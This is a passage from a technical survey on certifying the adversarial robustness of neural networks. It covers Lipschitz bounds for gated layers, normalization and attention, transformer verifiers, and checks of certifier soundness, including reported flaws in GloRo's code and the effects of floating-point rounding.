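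An upper bound therefore has to treat the units separately. Unit $a$ has the symmetric matrix $Q_a=\tfrac12u_a(w_av_a^T+v_aw_a^T)$, which has at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. Let $Q_a^+$ be its positive part, which keeps only the positive eigenvalue. The sigmoid lies between 0 and 1, so the unit adds at most $x^TQ_a^+x$ to the margin function, and

$$f(x)\le\lambda_{\max}\Big(\sum_aQ_a^+\Big)\|x\|^2.$$

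The negative parts give a lower bound in the same way. In the cancelling example, both sums are half the identity matrix, so the output lies between $-\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ and $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$. The output at $(-3,3)$ is $-0.45\|x\|^2$, and the coefficient approaches $-\tfrac12$ for longer inputs in the same direction.

Both results concern the size of the output, not its change, so neither gives a certified radius. As with a bilinear layer, the cross terms are missing, and here the sigmoids change too. The Hessian of one unit is

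$$s'(v\cdot x)\,(wv^T+vw^T)+(w\cdot x)\,s''(v\cdot x)\,vv^T.$$

For a bilinear unit, $s'=1$ and $s''=0$, which leaves a constant matrix. For SwiGLU, the second term grows with $w\cdot x$, so the curvature has no global bound either. Since $|s''|\le\tfrac12$, the curvature is bounded inside a ball, and the curvature certificate works there with its radius capped at the edge of the ball.

### Normalization limits the input but has a gain of its own

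Transformers normalize the vectors that enter each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector of $d$ entries by its root mean square, $\mathrm{rms}(x)=\|x\|/\sqrt d$, and multiplies each entry by a learned gain. If all gains equal $g$, the result has length $g\sqrt d$. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) points out that the limit $R$ for the next layer then depends only on the normalization's parameters. For $d=768$ and $g=1$, $R$ is 27.7.

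RMSNorm divides by $\mathrm{rms}(x)$, so its derivative has spectral norm $g/\mathrm{rms}(x)$, which grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. Implementations therefore divide by $\sqrt{\mathrm{rms}(x)^2+\varepsilon}$ instead, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive constant. This limits the spectral norm to at most $g/\sqrt\varepsilon$, or about 316 for $g=1$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$. For LayerNorm, the derivative can be large when the input has small variance, which includes vectors with large norm whose entries are nearly equal.

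Multiplying the largest gain by the largest output length would give $316\times27.7\approx8{,}760$ as the factor on $C$ for a normalized gated layer. But the gain is largest at zero, where the output is shortest. The product of gain and output length at the same input is

$$\sqrt d\,g^2\,\frac{\mathrm{rms}(x)}{\mathrm{rms}(x)^2+\varepsilon}\ \le\ \frac{\sqrt d\,g^2}{2\sqrt\varepsilon},$$

so the factor is really half as large, about 4,380.

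The gain is rarely a problem locally. If an input with 768 entries has a root mean square of 1, a perturbation of length 1 can lower the root mean square by at most $1/\sqrt{768}\approx 0.036$, so the gain is at most 1.04 throughout the ball of radius 1 around that input. The large gain matters for global bounds and for balls that reach vectors with almost no variance.

### Limiting rows and singular values together

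Pethick (2026), in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model*, used this analysis to obtain a global certificate for SwiGLU. Recurrent-depth models apply the same block many times, so small expansions accumulate and the block's Lipschitz constant has to stay close to 1. Pethick's argument bounds the derivative by the same $C\|x\|$ as above and then places a normalization before the block. Choosing $\varepsilon=g^2$ makes the largest gain exactly 1, and the normalized block has the global Lipschitz bound

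$$\tfrac12\sqrt d\,g\,C.$$

For $d=768$ and $g=1$, this is $13.9\,C$ instead of $4{,}380\,C$.

To keep $C$ small during training, one limits the row norms and spectral norms of $W$ and $V$. If these are at most $\rho$ and $\tau$ respectively, and $\|P\|\le1$, then $C\le2.1\,\rho\tau$. This bound depends only on the product $\rho\tau$, so one can choose the ratio $\rho/\tau$ freely. Pethick chooses it by considering an $m\times d$ matrix, with $m\ge d$, whose rows all have norm $\rho$ and whose singular values all equal $\tau$. The sum of its squared entries is $m\rho^2$ when computed from the rows and $d\tau^2$ when computed from the singular values, so $\rho/\tau=\sqrt{d/m}$.

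With four times as many hidden units as inputs, this ratio is $\tfrac12$. If only the spectral norm were limited, the bound would have to assume that a row's norm could equal the spectral norm. Limiting both therefore permits spectral norms $\sqrt2$ times as large for the same Lipschitz bound. For square matrices, the recommended ratio is 1 and the row limit is redundant.

Pethick tested the joint limit on an artificial ten-class problem with 64 inputs, labelled by another SwiGLU block with 256 hidden units. Among runs with at least 70% accuracy, the best median certified radius with the joint limit was 1.2 times as large as with a spectral limit alone. The highest accuracy was also slightly better, at 79.3% compared with 77.1%. When only eight hidden units of the labelling block had nonzero weights, the two limits performed equally well, so the benefit seems to depend on whether the task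 needs the layer's full width.

Several versions of $C$ are worth computing for a trained network. We can apply the row norm to either factor in each of the derivative's two products, which gives four valid bounds. For example, let $\|P\|=1$, both row norms be 1, and the spectral norms be 10 for the gate matrix and 2 for the value matrix.

| Norms in the bound | Value of $C$ |
|---|---|
| $1.1\,\|W\|_{\text{row}}\|V\|+\|V\|_{\text{row}}\|W\|$ | 13.0 |
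| $2.1\,\|V\|_{\text{row}}\|W\|$ | 4.2 |
| $2.1\,\|W\|_{\text{row}}\|V\|$ | 21.0 |
| $1.1\,\|V\|_{\text{row}}\|W\|+\|W\|_{\text{row}}\|V\|$ | 12.2 |

One can use the smallest. All four agree when both matrices have the same ratio of row norm to spectral norm.

Some transformers also multiply the output of attention by a sigmoid gate. If that output is never longer than $M$, the gate adds at most $\tfrac14M\|V\|_{\text{row}}$ to the slope before the output matrix is applied. This bound uses the row norm of the gate matrix $V$ instead of its spectral norm.

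### Why attention has no global bound

Self-attention replaces each vector, or token, in a sequence $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with a weighted average of all the tokens. The score of token $j$ for token $i$ is $x_i^TAx_j$, where $A$ combines the learned query and key matrices. Softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights $p_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and the output for that token is $M\sum_jp_{ij}x_j$, where $M$ is another learned matrix.

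A weighted average never leaves the range of the values it averages, so the output can't grow faster than the tokens. The slope can, as Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token is a single number, $M=1$ and $A$ is a number $a$. If $x_i=0$, all its scores are zero and the weights are equal. The derivative of output $i$ with respect to $x_i$ is then

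$$\frac1n+a\,\mathrm{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

The variance appears in the derivative because a small change in $x_i$ shifts attention weight from tokens at one end of the range to tokens at the other. Spreading the other tokens further apart makes the derivative arbitrarily large.

Suppose $a=1$ and the tokens are 0, 10 and $-10$. The first output is 0 and its derivative is 67. Raising the first token to 0.1 increases the weight on the token 10 to about two thirds and moves the output to 5.8. Kim and colleagues proved the result for every $p$-norm and for attention with several heads, which run in parallel with separate matrices. The result also holds when the queries and keys have biases.

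### Attention on tokens of limited length

When every token has length at most $R$, attention does have a finite Lipschitz constant. Castin and colleagues proved the bound

$$L\le\sqrt3\,\|M\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

which grows with the square root of the sequence length and roughly with the square of the token length. With $\|A\|=\|M\|=1$ and 100 tokens, it is 39 for $R=1$ but about 26,600 for $R=27.7$. A network's bound multiplies such numbers across its layers.

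The factor $\sqrt n$ appears because many tokens may attend to the same one. If all $n$ outputs copy token 1, moving that token by a distance $h$ moves every output by $h$, and the whole output by $\sqrt n\,h$. Castin and colleagues showed that such growth can occur, finding a lower bound of $\tfrac12\sqrt{n-1}$ with $M=I$ for sequence lengths up to a limit that grows exponentially with $R^2$. Values they measured in BERT and GPT-2 put this limit far beyond any practical length. But the local constant is only 1 when all tokens are identical and $M=I$.

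There is also a bound that doesn't depend on the sequence length at all,

$$L\le\|M\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,e^{2\|A\|R^2}.$$

With all norms and $R$ equal to 1, this bound is 29.6, which is tighter than the other bound for sequences of 59 or more tokens. At $R=10$ it is about $10^{89}$. Two very unequal clusters of tokens can produce this exponential growth when the sequence is long enough, so it isn't just a weakness of the proof.

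For tokens in general position, scaling them up eventually stops increasing the local Lipschitz constant. Each token then puts nearly all its weight on its single best match, and the constant approaches a value of at most $\|M\|\sqrt n$, whatever the value of $R$. The exceptions are inputs where a token has two equally good matches, as the zero token does in the proof by Kim and colleagues. These inputs form a set of measure zero, but a ball around an ordinary input can still contain them, so a certificate has to cover them.

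Castin and colleagues computed the largest singular value of the Jacobian of single attention layers on real text, using sequences of up to 100 tokens. In BERT and in an untrained GPT-2, it grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ with sequence length $n$, slower than the worst case. On inputs they constructed to be sensitive, it grew like $\sqrt n$. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$ on real text, apparently because the norm of the token vectors after LayerNorm was correlated with sequence length.

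The theoretical results mostly treat one head at a time. For several heads, the standard bound sums the heads' Lipschitz constants, each multiplied by the norm of that head's output matrix, without accounting for cancellation between heads. Luo and colleagues list further bounds that hold within a ball around a given input.

### Other forms of attention

Changing the scores can remove the need to limit the tokens. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with a negative squared distance, so that the weight of token $j$ for token $i$ is proportional to $\exp(-\|x_i^TW_Q-x_j^TW_K\|^2/c)$ for a constant $c$. They also require the query and key matrices to be equal. Each token is then at distance zero from itself, and a token at squared distance $z$ (in units of $c$) has relative weight $e^{-z}$. Distant tokens are now nearly irrelevant, and the weighted average of $z$ over all tokens is at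 most the solution $y$ of

$$y\,e^{y+1}=n-1.$$

This solution is 2.6 for 100 tokens and 6.4 for 10,000, and it replaces the unbounded variance in the earlier proof. The resulting bound grows like $\sqrt n\log n$ in the Euclidean norm and $\log n$ in the $\ell_\infty$ norm. The argument fails when the matrices are unequal, because a query can then be equally far from many widely spread keys.

*LipsFormer* (2023) cites evidence from Kim and colleagues that making the two matrices equal lowers performance, and proposes cosine similarity instead. Its attention divides queries, keys and values by their lengths, with a small constant $\varepsilon$ to prevent division by zero. The layer is Lipschitz if the weight matrices have bounded norms, but a small $\varepsilon$ leads to the same large gain as in RMSNorm.

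Sinkhorn attention removes the dependence on sequence length. It rescales the weights until every column sums to 1 as well as every row, so the outputs can't all copy the same token. Such a matrix is an average of permutation matrices, and multiplying by it never lengthens the sequence. Pethick combines it with normalized inputs and scores that stay between $-B$ and $B$. The proved Lipschitz bound is

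$$(1+2Be^{4B})\,\|W_V\|\,\|W_O\|,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the value and output matrices. The proof also shows that, within a row, no weight exceeds another by more than a factor of $e^{4B}$.

| Limit on the scores, $B$ | Largest ratio of two weights in a row | Lipschitz bound with $\|W_V\|=\|W_O\|=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 8.4 |
| 1 | 55 | 110 |

A good bound therefore requires nearly uniform attention, but trained transformers tend to concentrate each token's attention weights on a few other tokens. The true constant may be smaller than the bound, because the proof combines several worst cases.

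### Training transformers under a Lipschitz bound

Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, tested how much accuracy a language model loses when training enforces a bound throughout. They changed the architecture in four ways:

1. They removed layer normalization, so that no operation has an unlimited gain.
2. They divided the attention scores by the dimension $d$ of the query and key vectors instead of $\sqrt d$. With this scaling, attention is 1-Lipschitz if no token has a root mean square above 1.
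3. They replaced the usual residual connection, $x+\mathrm{block}(x)$, by the weighted average $\tfrac{N-1}N\,x+\tfrac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x)$, where $N$ is the number of layers. With 1-Lipschitz blocks, 24 ordinary residual connections have a bound of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million. The average keeps it at 1.
4. They used GELU divided by 1.1289, its largest slope, as the activation.

After every training step, they also reduced the norm of any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a limit $\sigma_{\max}$. This norm is a rescaled spectral norm, equal to the largest possible ratio of the output's root mean square to the input's.

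The Lipschitz bound for the finished network combines the bounds of its blocks. The attention bound depends on the size of the activations, so that size must first be bounded at each layer. With $\sigma_{\max}=1$, neither the activation bounds nor the attention bounds grow from layer to layer. With a larger limit, the activation bounds grow with depth, which makes the attention bounds grow too.

The main experiments used models with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text.

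| Model | Training tokens | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint, with normalization | 0.7 billion | None | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| $\sigma_{\max}=1$ | 0.7 billion | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| $\sigma_{\max}=8$ | 0.7 billion | $10^{110}$ | 36.5% | 292 |
| $\sigma_{\max}=16$ | 2.8 billion | $10^{264}$ | 39.5% | 160 |

To match the unconstrained model, the constrained model needed four times as much training data, and its Lipschitz bound rose to $10^{264}$, too large for any certificate. Newhouse and colleagues suspect the bound is loose because the activations stayed small on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Small activations on typical text don't rule out steep slopes elsewhere, but the true constant seems unlikely to be anywhere near that large.

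Even the bound of 10 is less useful than it sounds, because it uses root mean squares instead of Euclidean norms. It limits the root mean square change in the output to 10 times that of the most changed input token. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the bound still allows one score to change by $10\times\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx2{,}200$ times the size of the perturbation if the others stay fixed. A certificate would need a separate bound on the difference between two scores.

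Small models did better. A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached 60% accuracy on Shakespeare's text. Its loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not be well tuned.

The robustness tests used image classifiers without attention. Two CIFAR-10 networks had the same clean accuracy, about 45%, but one had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other 7,618.8. Under attack, the accuracy of the network with the smaller bound fell more slowly as the perturbation grew.

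### Bounding products with planes

Verifiers for trained transformers don't use one Lipschitz constant for the whole network. They compute a range for every unit over the allowed inputs and bound each operation by linear functions on that range. For a product $xy$, with $x$ between $l_x$ and $u_x$ and $y$ between $l_y$ and $u_y$, the linear bounds come from inequalities such as $(x-l_x)(y-l_y)\ge0$. Multiplying out the four inequalities of this kind gives the McCormick bounds:

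$$xy\ \ge\ l_yx+l_xy-l_xl_y,\qquad xy\ \ge\ u_yx+u_xy-u_xu_y,$$
$$xy\ \le\ u_yx+l_xy-l_xu_y,\qquad xy\ \le\ l_yx+u_xy-u_xl_y.$$

For $x$ between 1 and 3 and $y$ between 2 and 4, both lower planes give 5 at the midpoint $(2,3)$ and both upper planes give 7, while the product $xy$ is 6. The error at the midpoint is the product of the two half-widths, so halving both ranges divides it by four. Each plane is exact along two adjacent edges of the rectangle and least accurate at the corner opposite the one where those edges meet.

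*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) presented the first transformer verifier, which uses these bounds. Softmax also needs linear bounds for the exponential and for division, which the paper treats as multiplication by a reciprocal. Substituting the linear bounds into one another, from the output back to the input, gives a lower bound on the margin that is linear in the input. The minimum of this bound over a ball has a closed formula, as for a linear classifier. The same planes work for a gated layer, given a range for $s(Vx)$.

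Like plain intervals, the planes treat the two factors as independent. When $x$ ranges from $-1$ to 1, they therefore allow $x\cdot x$ to be $-1$ even at $x=0$. The eigenvalues of a bilinear layer's interaction matrix do capture the relation between the factors.

Shi and colleagues use one fixed lower plane and one fixed upper plane for every product. Keeping both planes on each side would be tighter, but the number of combinations would grow exponentially through the network. Two groups instead mix the planes. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two lower planes, then

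$$(1-\alpha)\,p_1+\alpha\,p_2$$

is also a valid lower plane for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, derive this by writing the larger of the two planes as $p_1+\mathrm{ReLU}(p_2-p_1)$ and applying a standard linear bound to the ReLU. Gradient descent then adjusts the $\alpha$ of every product to raise the lower bound on the margin. Stopping early is safe because every choice of $\alpha$ gives a valid bound.

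Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, propose the same mixture and show that all its planes have the same average error over the rectangle. The gain therefore comes from choosing planes that are accurate where the margin is lowest. They tested networks with up to three attention layers, four heads and layer widths of 256 and 512 on two review datasets, Yelp and SST. The perturbation changes one token's vector. The table gives the average certified Euclidean radius.

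| Attention layers | Yelp, fixed planes | Yelp, mixed planes | SST, fixed planes | SST, mixed planes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.307 | 0.323 | 0.466 | 0.468 |
| 2 | 0.211 | 0.221 | 0.329 | 0.336 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.142 | 0.271 | 0.279 |

The improvement is at most 9%. Checking one radius for a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with mixed planes and up to 21 seconds with fixed ones. Finding the largest certifiable radius took about 15 such checks. The certified radius falls with depth in every column, but there are no attacks for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the drop comes from looser bounds and how much from less robust networks.

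Liu and colleagues certified models with up to six layers of width 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compact pretrained model with four layers. They perturbed one word's vector and limited the sum of the absolute changes to it. At six layers, the certified radius was up to 3.6 times as large with optimized planes as with fixed ones, while at one layer the difference was small. Their standard models normalize without dividing by the standard deviation, which is the step with the large gain.

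These networks are tiny compared with current language models, and the certificates cover a change to only one word. A certificate covers replacing that word with a synonym only if the synonym's vector lies inside the certified ball around the original word's vector.

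## Checking a certificate: numerical soundness, attacks and rival methods

Every certificate depends on numbers that a program computes, such as spectral norms, eigenvalues or slope bounds. If one of these numbers is even slightly wrong in the unsafe direction, a correct theorem no longer guarantees the certificate. The easiest thing to check is how the program computes its norms.

### Bounding the norm from the safe side

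Underestimating the spectral norm of a matrix $M$ makes the certified radius too large. Power iteration, the standard method for computing this norm, errs in that direction. It starts from a random vector $v$, repeatedly replaces $v$ with $M^TMv$, and returns $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. The spectral norm is the maximum of this ratio over all nonzero vectors, so the returned value cannot exceed it.

The matrix $M=\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.9)$ has norm 1, and the start vector $(0.1,\,1)$ lies mostly along the axis with the smaller singular value. Power iteration estimates the norm as 0.901 at the start, then 0.902, 0.902, 0.904, 0.905 and 0.908 over the next five steps. A program that stops once the estimate changes by less than 1% would stop after the first step, with an error of 10%. Even using 0.908 makes the radius 10% too large for one layer, and 2.6 times the correct value for a stack of ten such layers.

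Power iteration is slow here because each step multiplies the ratio of the unwanted component to the top one by $(0.9/1)^2=0.81$. In general, this factor is the squared ratio of the second-largest singular value to the largest. If the start vector has no component along the top direction, the method never finds that direction in exact arithmetic.

Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, introduced a method that approaches the norm from above:

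1. Replace $M$ by $M^TM$, which squares every singular value. Repeat this $k$ times to get a matrix $M_k$.
2. Compute the Frobenius norm of $M_k$. It equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the spectral norm.
3. Take the $2^k$-th root to undo the squaring.

In terms of the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the original matrix,

$$\|M\|\ \le\ \|M_k\|_F^{1/2^k}=\Big(\sum_i\sigma_i^{2^{k+1}}\Big)^{1/2^{k+1}}.$$

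For $\mathrm{diag}(1,\,0.9)$, the bounds for $k=0,1,2,3,5$ are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.00002. Stopping early weakens the certificate but never makes it false. A program must also rescale the matrix at each step to avoid overflow. It must undo the rescaling at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

The formula also limits how loose the bound can be. With $n$ singular values, the bound after $k$ steps is at most $n^{1/2^{k+1}}$ times the norm. For 512 singular values and 12 steps, the excess is less than 0.1%. The worst case is an orthogonal matrix, whose singular values are all equal. Power iteration is exact for such a matrix, since the matrix stretches every vector by the same factor. In a test by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the limit of numerical precision in fewer than 12 steps, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000.

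Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, which is impractical for the huge matrix of a convolutional layer. If the convolution wraps around the image's edges, one can apply the method to the layer's small Fourier blocks, one per frequency, and take the largest bound. But most convolutional layers pad the image with zeros, and the norm can then be larger. For a row of three pixels and a kernel that subtracts each pixel's left neighbour, the norm is 1.732 with wrapping and 1.802 with zero padding. The difference is small for large images, but a certificate requires the norm of the layer that the network uses. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) extends Gram iteration to zero padding by convolving the kernel with itself instead of multiplying matrices.

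For a quadratic layer, the certificate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the interaction matrix $Q$, but power iteration finds the eigenvalue of largest absolute value. For $Q=\mathrm{diag}(3,-1)$, it returns 3 instead of $-1$. Subtracting a multiple of the identity first fixes this. Power iteration on $Q-3I=\mathrm{diag}(0,-4)$ finds $-4$, and adding 3 back gives $-1$. The estimate is still unsafe, because power iteration approaches the smallest eigenvalue from above. Gram iteration again gives a safe bound. It computes an upper bound $b$ on $\|Q-sI\|$, and $\lambda_{\min}\ge s-b$ for any shift $s$.

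### Errors inside the certifier

In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found three ways to make the certifier in GloRo's published code issue false certificates. GloRo trains a network with an extra class for inputs without a certificate.

One flaw was in the power iteration, where the program divided the vector after each step by its length plus $10^{-9}$ to avoid dividing by zero. If a layer's weights are tiny, $M^TMv$ can be much shorter than $10^{-9}$. The division then leaves a vector far shorter than 1, and the norm estimate comes out too small. For a layer with the single weight $10^{-5}$, the program's estimate was $9.43\times10^{-6}$.

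Anyone who supplies the weights can make this error much larger. Halving all weights in the second-to-last layer and doubling those in the last layer leaves the network's function unchanged, but repeating this enough times makes the program's computed Lipschitz constants far too small. Tobler and colleagues did this to an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy, and the program gave it a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images that the program had certified as robust. The certified accuracy was implausibly high, since networks that Singla and Feizi trained specifically for low curvature reached at most 70% at the same radius.

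Another flaw concerned ties. The program raised each rival class's score by the most it could gain on the predicted class within the radius, then checked whether any rival now had the higher score. It should have skipped only the predicted class, but it skipped every class tied for the highest score. If all the scores were equal, no rivals remained, and the program certified the input at every radius. Such an input lies on the decision boundary, so no positive radius should be certified. Tobler and colleagues used gradient descent to find inputs of this kind for networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

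The last flaw came from rounding. For a toy network with weights of about $10^{-38}$, near the smallest that 32-bit floating point stores at full precision, the program computed Lipschitz constants of exactly zero and therefore certified every input at every radius.

Their replacement uses Gram iteration and exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks proofs about the code. To keep the fractions short, the program truncates the matrix after each Gram step and adds a bound on the truncation error to the norm. On three networks trained with GloRo, it certified between 0.02 and 0.30 percentage points fewer test images than the flawed program did, so the flaws seem to matter little for ordinary weights. With exact arithmetic, computing the norms is slow. It took 17 minutes for the MNIST network and 19 hours for the CIFAR-10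 one. Checking each image then takes about 8 milliseconds.

### Rounding in the network itself

The verified certifier's guarantee applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, but networks in practice round after every operation. A network with rounding has no Lipschitz constant, because two almost identical inputs can give outputs that differ by a rounding step. The certifier's bounds are usually loose, which might leave enough slack to absorb such errors. Murray (2026) tested this in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* and found that the slack is not guaranteed to be enough.

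For inputs very close to the decision boundary, Murray found false certificates at radii between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$, which are too small to matter in practice. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificate.

Murray then added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, and an output bias to cancel it. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes most of the detail in the hidden values before the output bias subtracts the million. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%, and the verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found a valid image within the radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to the Fashion-MNIST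 and CIFAR-10 networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

To make the certificate sound for the rounded network, Murray requires a larger margin. If $\hat f(x)$ is the margin from the rounded network and $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of the exact margin function, the condition at radius $r$ is

$$\hat f(x)\ >\ L\,r+E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}}.$$

$E_{\text{centre}}$ bounds the rounding error in the margin at $x$, and $E_{\text{ball}}$ bounds it everywhere in the ball. The proof goes from the rounded margin at $x$ to the exact one, uses the Lipschitz constant to bound the exact margin at $x+\delta$, and then goes to the rounded margin at $x+\delta$. One computes both error bounds layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by at most roughly its spectral norm, and adds new error in proportion to the size of its inputs and, roughly, to the number of terms in each sum.

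The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified. HIGGS is a particle physics dataset. For the last column, Murray also ran each network once per input in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measured values to tighten the error bounds.

| Dataset | Radius | Ignoring rounding | Worst-case rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
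| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs are long compared with the radius. The rounding terms grow with the length of the input, while $Lr$ grows with the radius. The ratio of input length to radius is 207 for CIFAR-10. A network with the same architecture for handwritten characters has a ratio of 35 and loses only 1.2 points.

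Running the networks in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the loss, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing. The 16-bit result matters for very large certified networks such as LipNeXt, which uses 16-bit arithmetic to save computation. Most published certificates, whether from Lipschitz methods or other verifiers, assume exact arithmetic.

Murray also cut the time to compute the CIFAR-10 network's norms from many hours to 19.5 seconds by running Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adding a proved bound on its rounding error. The norms agreed with the exact calculation to about ten digits. The theorems have computer-checked proofs, but the certifier is an ordinary Python program, so it could contain bugs like those in the GloRo code.

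### Attacking inside the radius

If an attack changes the predicted class with a perturbation shorter than the certified radius, the certificate is false. To check this, a reviewer should compute the perturbation's length in high precision and run the network in the arithmetic that the certificate covers. Otherwise, rounding can create a false counterexample or hide a real one.

A failed attack is weaker evidence. Murray's attacks on ordinary test images found nothing wrong with certificates that were unsound in principle, and the GloRo code gives nearly correct results for ordinary weights. Changes with a known correct outcome test a certifier more severely:

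- Halve one layer's weights and double the next layer's, many times over. In a ReLU network without biases, the function and the product of the norms stay the same, so the certified radii should too.
- Find an input where two classes tie for the highest score. Its certified radius must be zero.
- Add a large bias and cancel it in the next layer. A certifier that accounts for rounding should now certify less, or nothing. Murray's certified nothing on the sabotaged networks.

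Attacks also limit how many robust images a valid certifier can have failed to certify. On the MNIST network of Tobler and colleagues, the certifier proved that 95.74% of test images were robust at radius 0.3, and attacks showed that at most 97.46% could be. At most 1.72% of test images were therefore robust but not certified. On their CIFAR-10 network, Murray's attacks succeeded on 33.4% of test images at radius 0.141 and the certifier proved 46.1% robust, which leaves 20.5% undecided. For these images, the bound may be too loose or the attack too weak. A tighter certifier can settle some of them.

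### Other certifiers on the same network

Certified accuracies from different papers usually describe different networks, so they show little about which certifier is better. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares several certifiers on the same networks with the same Euclidean radii.

Many leading verifiers propagate linear bounds through the network, as the transformer verifiers do. They handle a Euclidean ball poorly because they bound each unit separately, which amounts to replacing the ball with the smallest box around it. In $n$ dimensions, the corners of that box are $\sqrt n$ times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball, which is a factor of 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

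SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds but recomputes their constant terms for the ball. Take $f(x)=-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ on the unit ball around the origin. Ordinary bound propagation gives

$$f(x)\ \ge\ -\tfrac12x_1-\tfrac12x_2-1,$$

which falls to $-1.707$ inside the ball. The constant $-1$ is the sum of two worst cases of $-\tfrac12$, one for each unit, but both can't occur at once inside the ball. SDP-CROWN replaces the sum $\tfrac12+\tfrac12$ by the Euclidean length of $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, which is 0.707. The lower bound becomes $-1.414$, the true minimum.

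For balls not centred at the origin, the constant comes from a semidefinite program that reduces to a formula with one free parameter. Any non-negative value of this parameter gives a valid bound, so the method needs only one extra number per layer and no semidefinite solver.

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on the first 200 test images, with computing times in brackets. The time for the product of spectral norms is the total for the network, and the other times are averages per image. GCP-CROWN combines bound propagation, branch-and-bound, and additional constraints.

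| Network and radius | Product of norms | GCP-CROWN | SDP-CROWN | Upper limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1.0 | 29 (0.02 s) | 41 (173 s) | 32.5 (2.5 s) | 54 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, 0.3 | 77.5 (0.1 s) | 19.5 (248 s) | 81.5 (12 s) | 84.5 |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B, 24/255 | 33 (0.3 s) | 3 (290 s) | 49.5 (16 s) | 59.5 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional, 8/255 | 47.5 (1.2 s) | 6 (286 s) | 63.5 (73 s) | 72.5 |

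On the convolutional networks, the product bound certified far more images than GCP-CROWN in a tiny fraction of the time. But Chiu and colleagues had trained all the networks to have a small product bound, which favours Lipschitz methods. Even so, SDP-CROWN certified up to 16.5 percentage points more images than the product bound. LipSDP hardly improved on the product bound, certifying 30.5% and 78.5% of images on the two MNIST networks in the table, and it took 0.9 hours for the second. A full semidefinite program came within one percentage point of the attack limit on the fully connected network (53%), but it took 0.3 hours per image and was too slow for the other networks.

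The choice of certifier probably matters less than the choice of network. LipNeXt reaches over 70% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255 using only the product bound, because its layers keep that bound fairly tight.

Rounding can also change the ranking of certifiers. Murray compared the Lipschitz certifier with DeepPoly, a bound-propagation method, on the CIFAR-10 network. DeepPoly had the easier task because it had to certify only a box inside the ball. Without accounting for rounding, DeepPoly's certified accuracy was 41.3% and the Lipschitz method's was 36.0%. Accounting for 32-bit rounding reduced DeepPoly's accuracy to 3.0%, even though the calculation counted only part of its rounding error, and reduced that of the Lipschitz method with measurements to 27.5%. DeepPoly took 172 milliseconds per image on a data-centre GPU, while the Lipschitz method took 14 milliseconds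 on a laptop processor.

### Semidefinite certifiers and random noise

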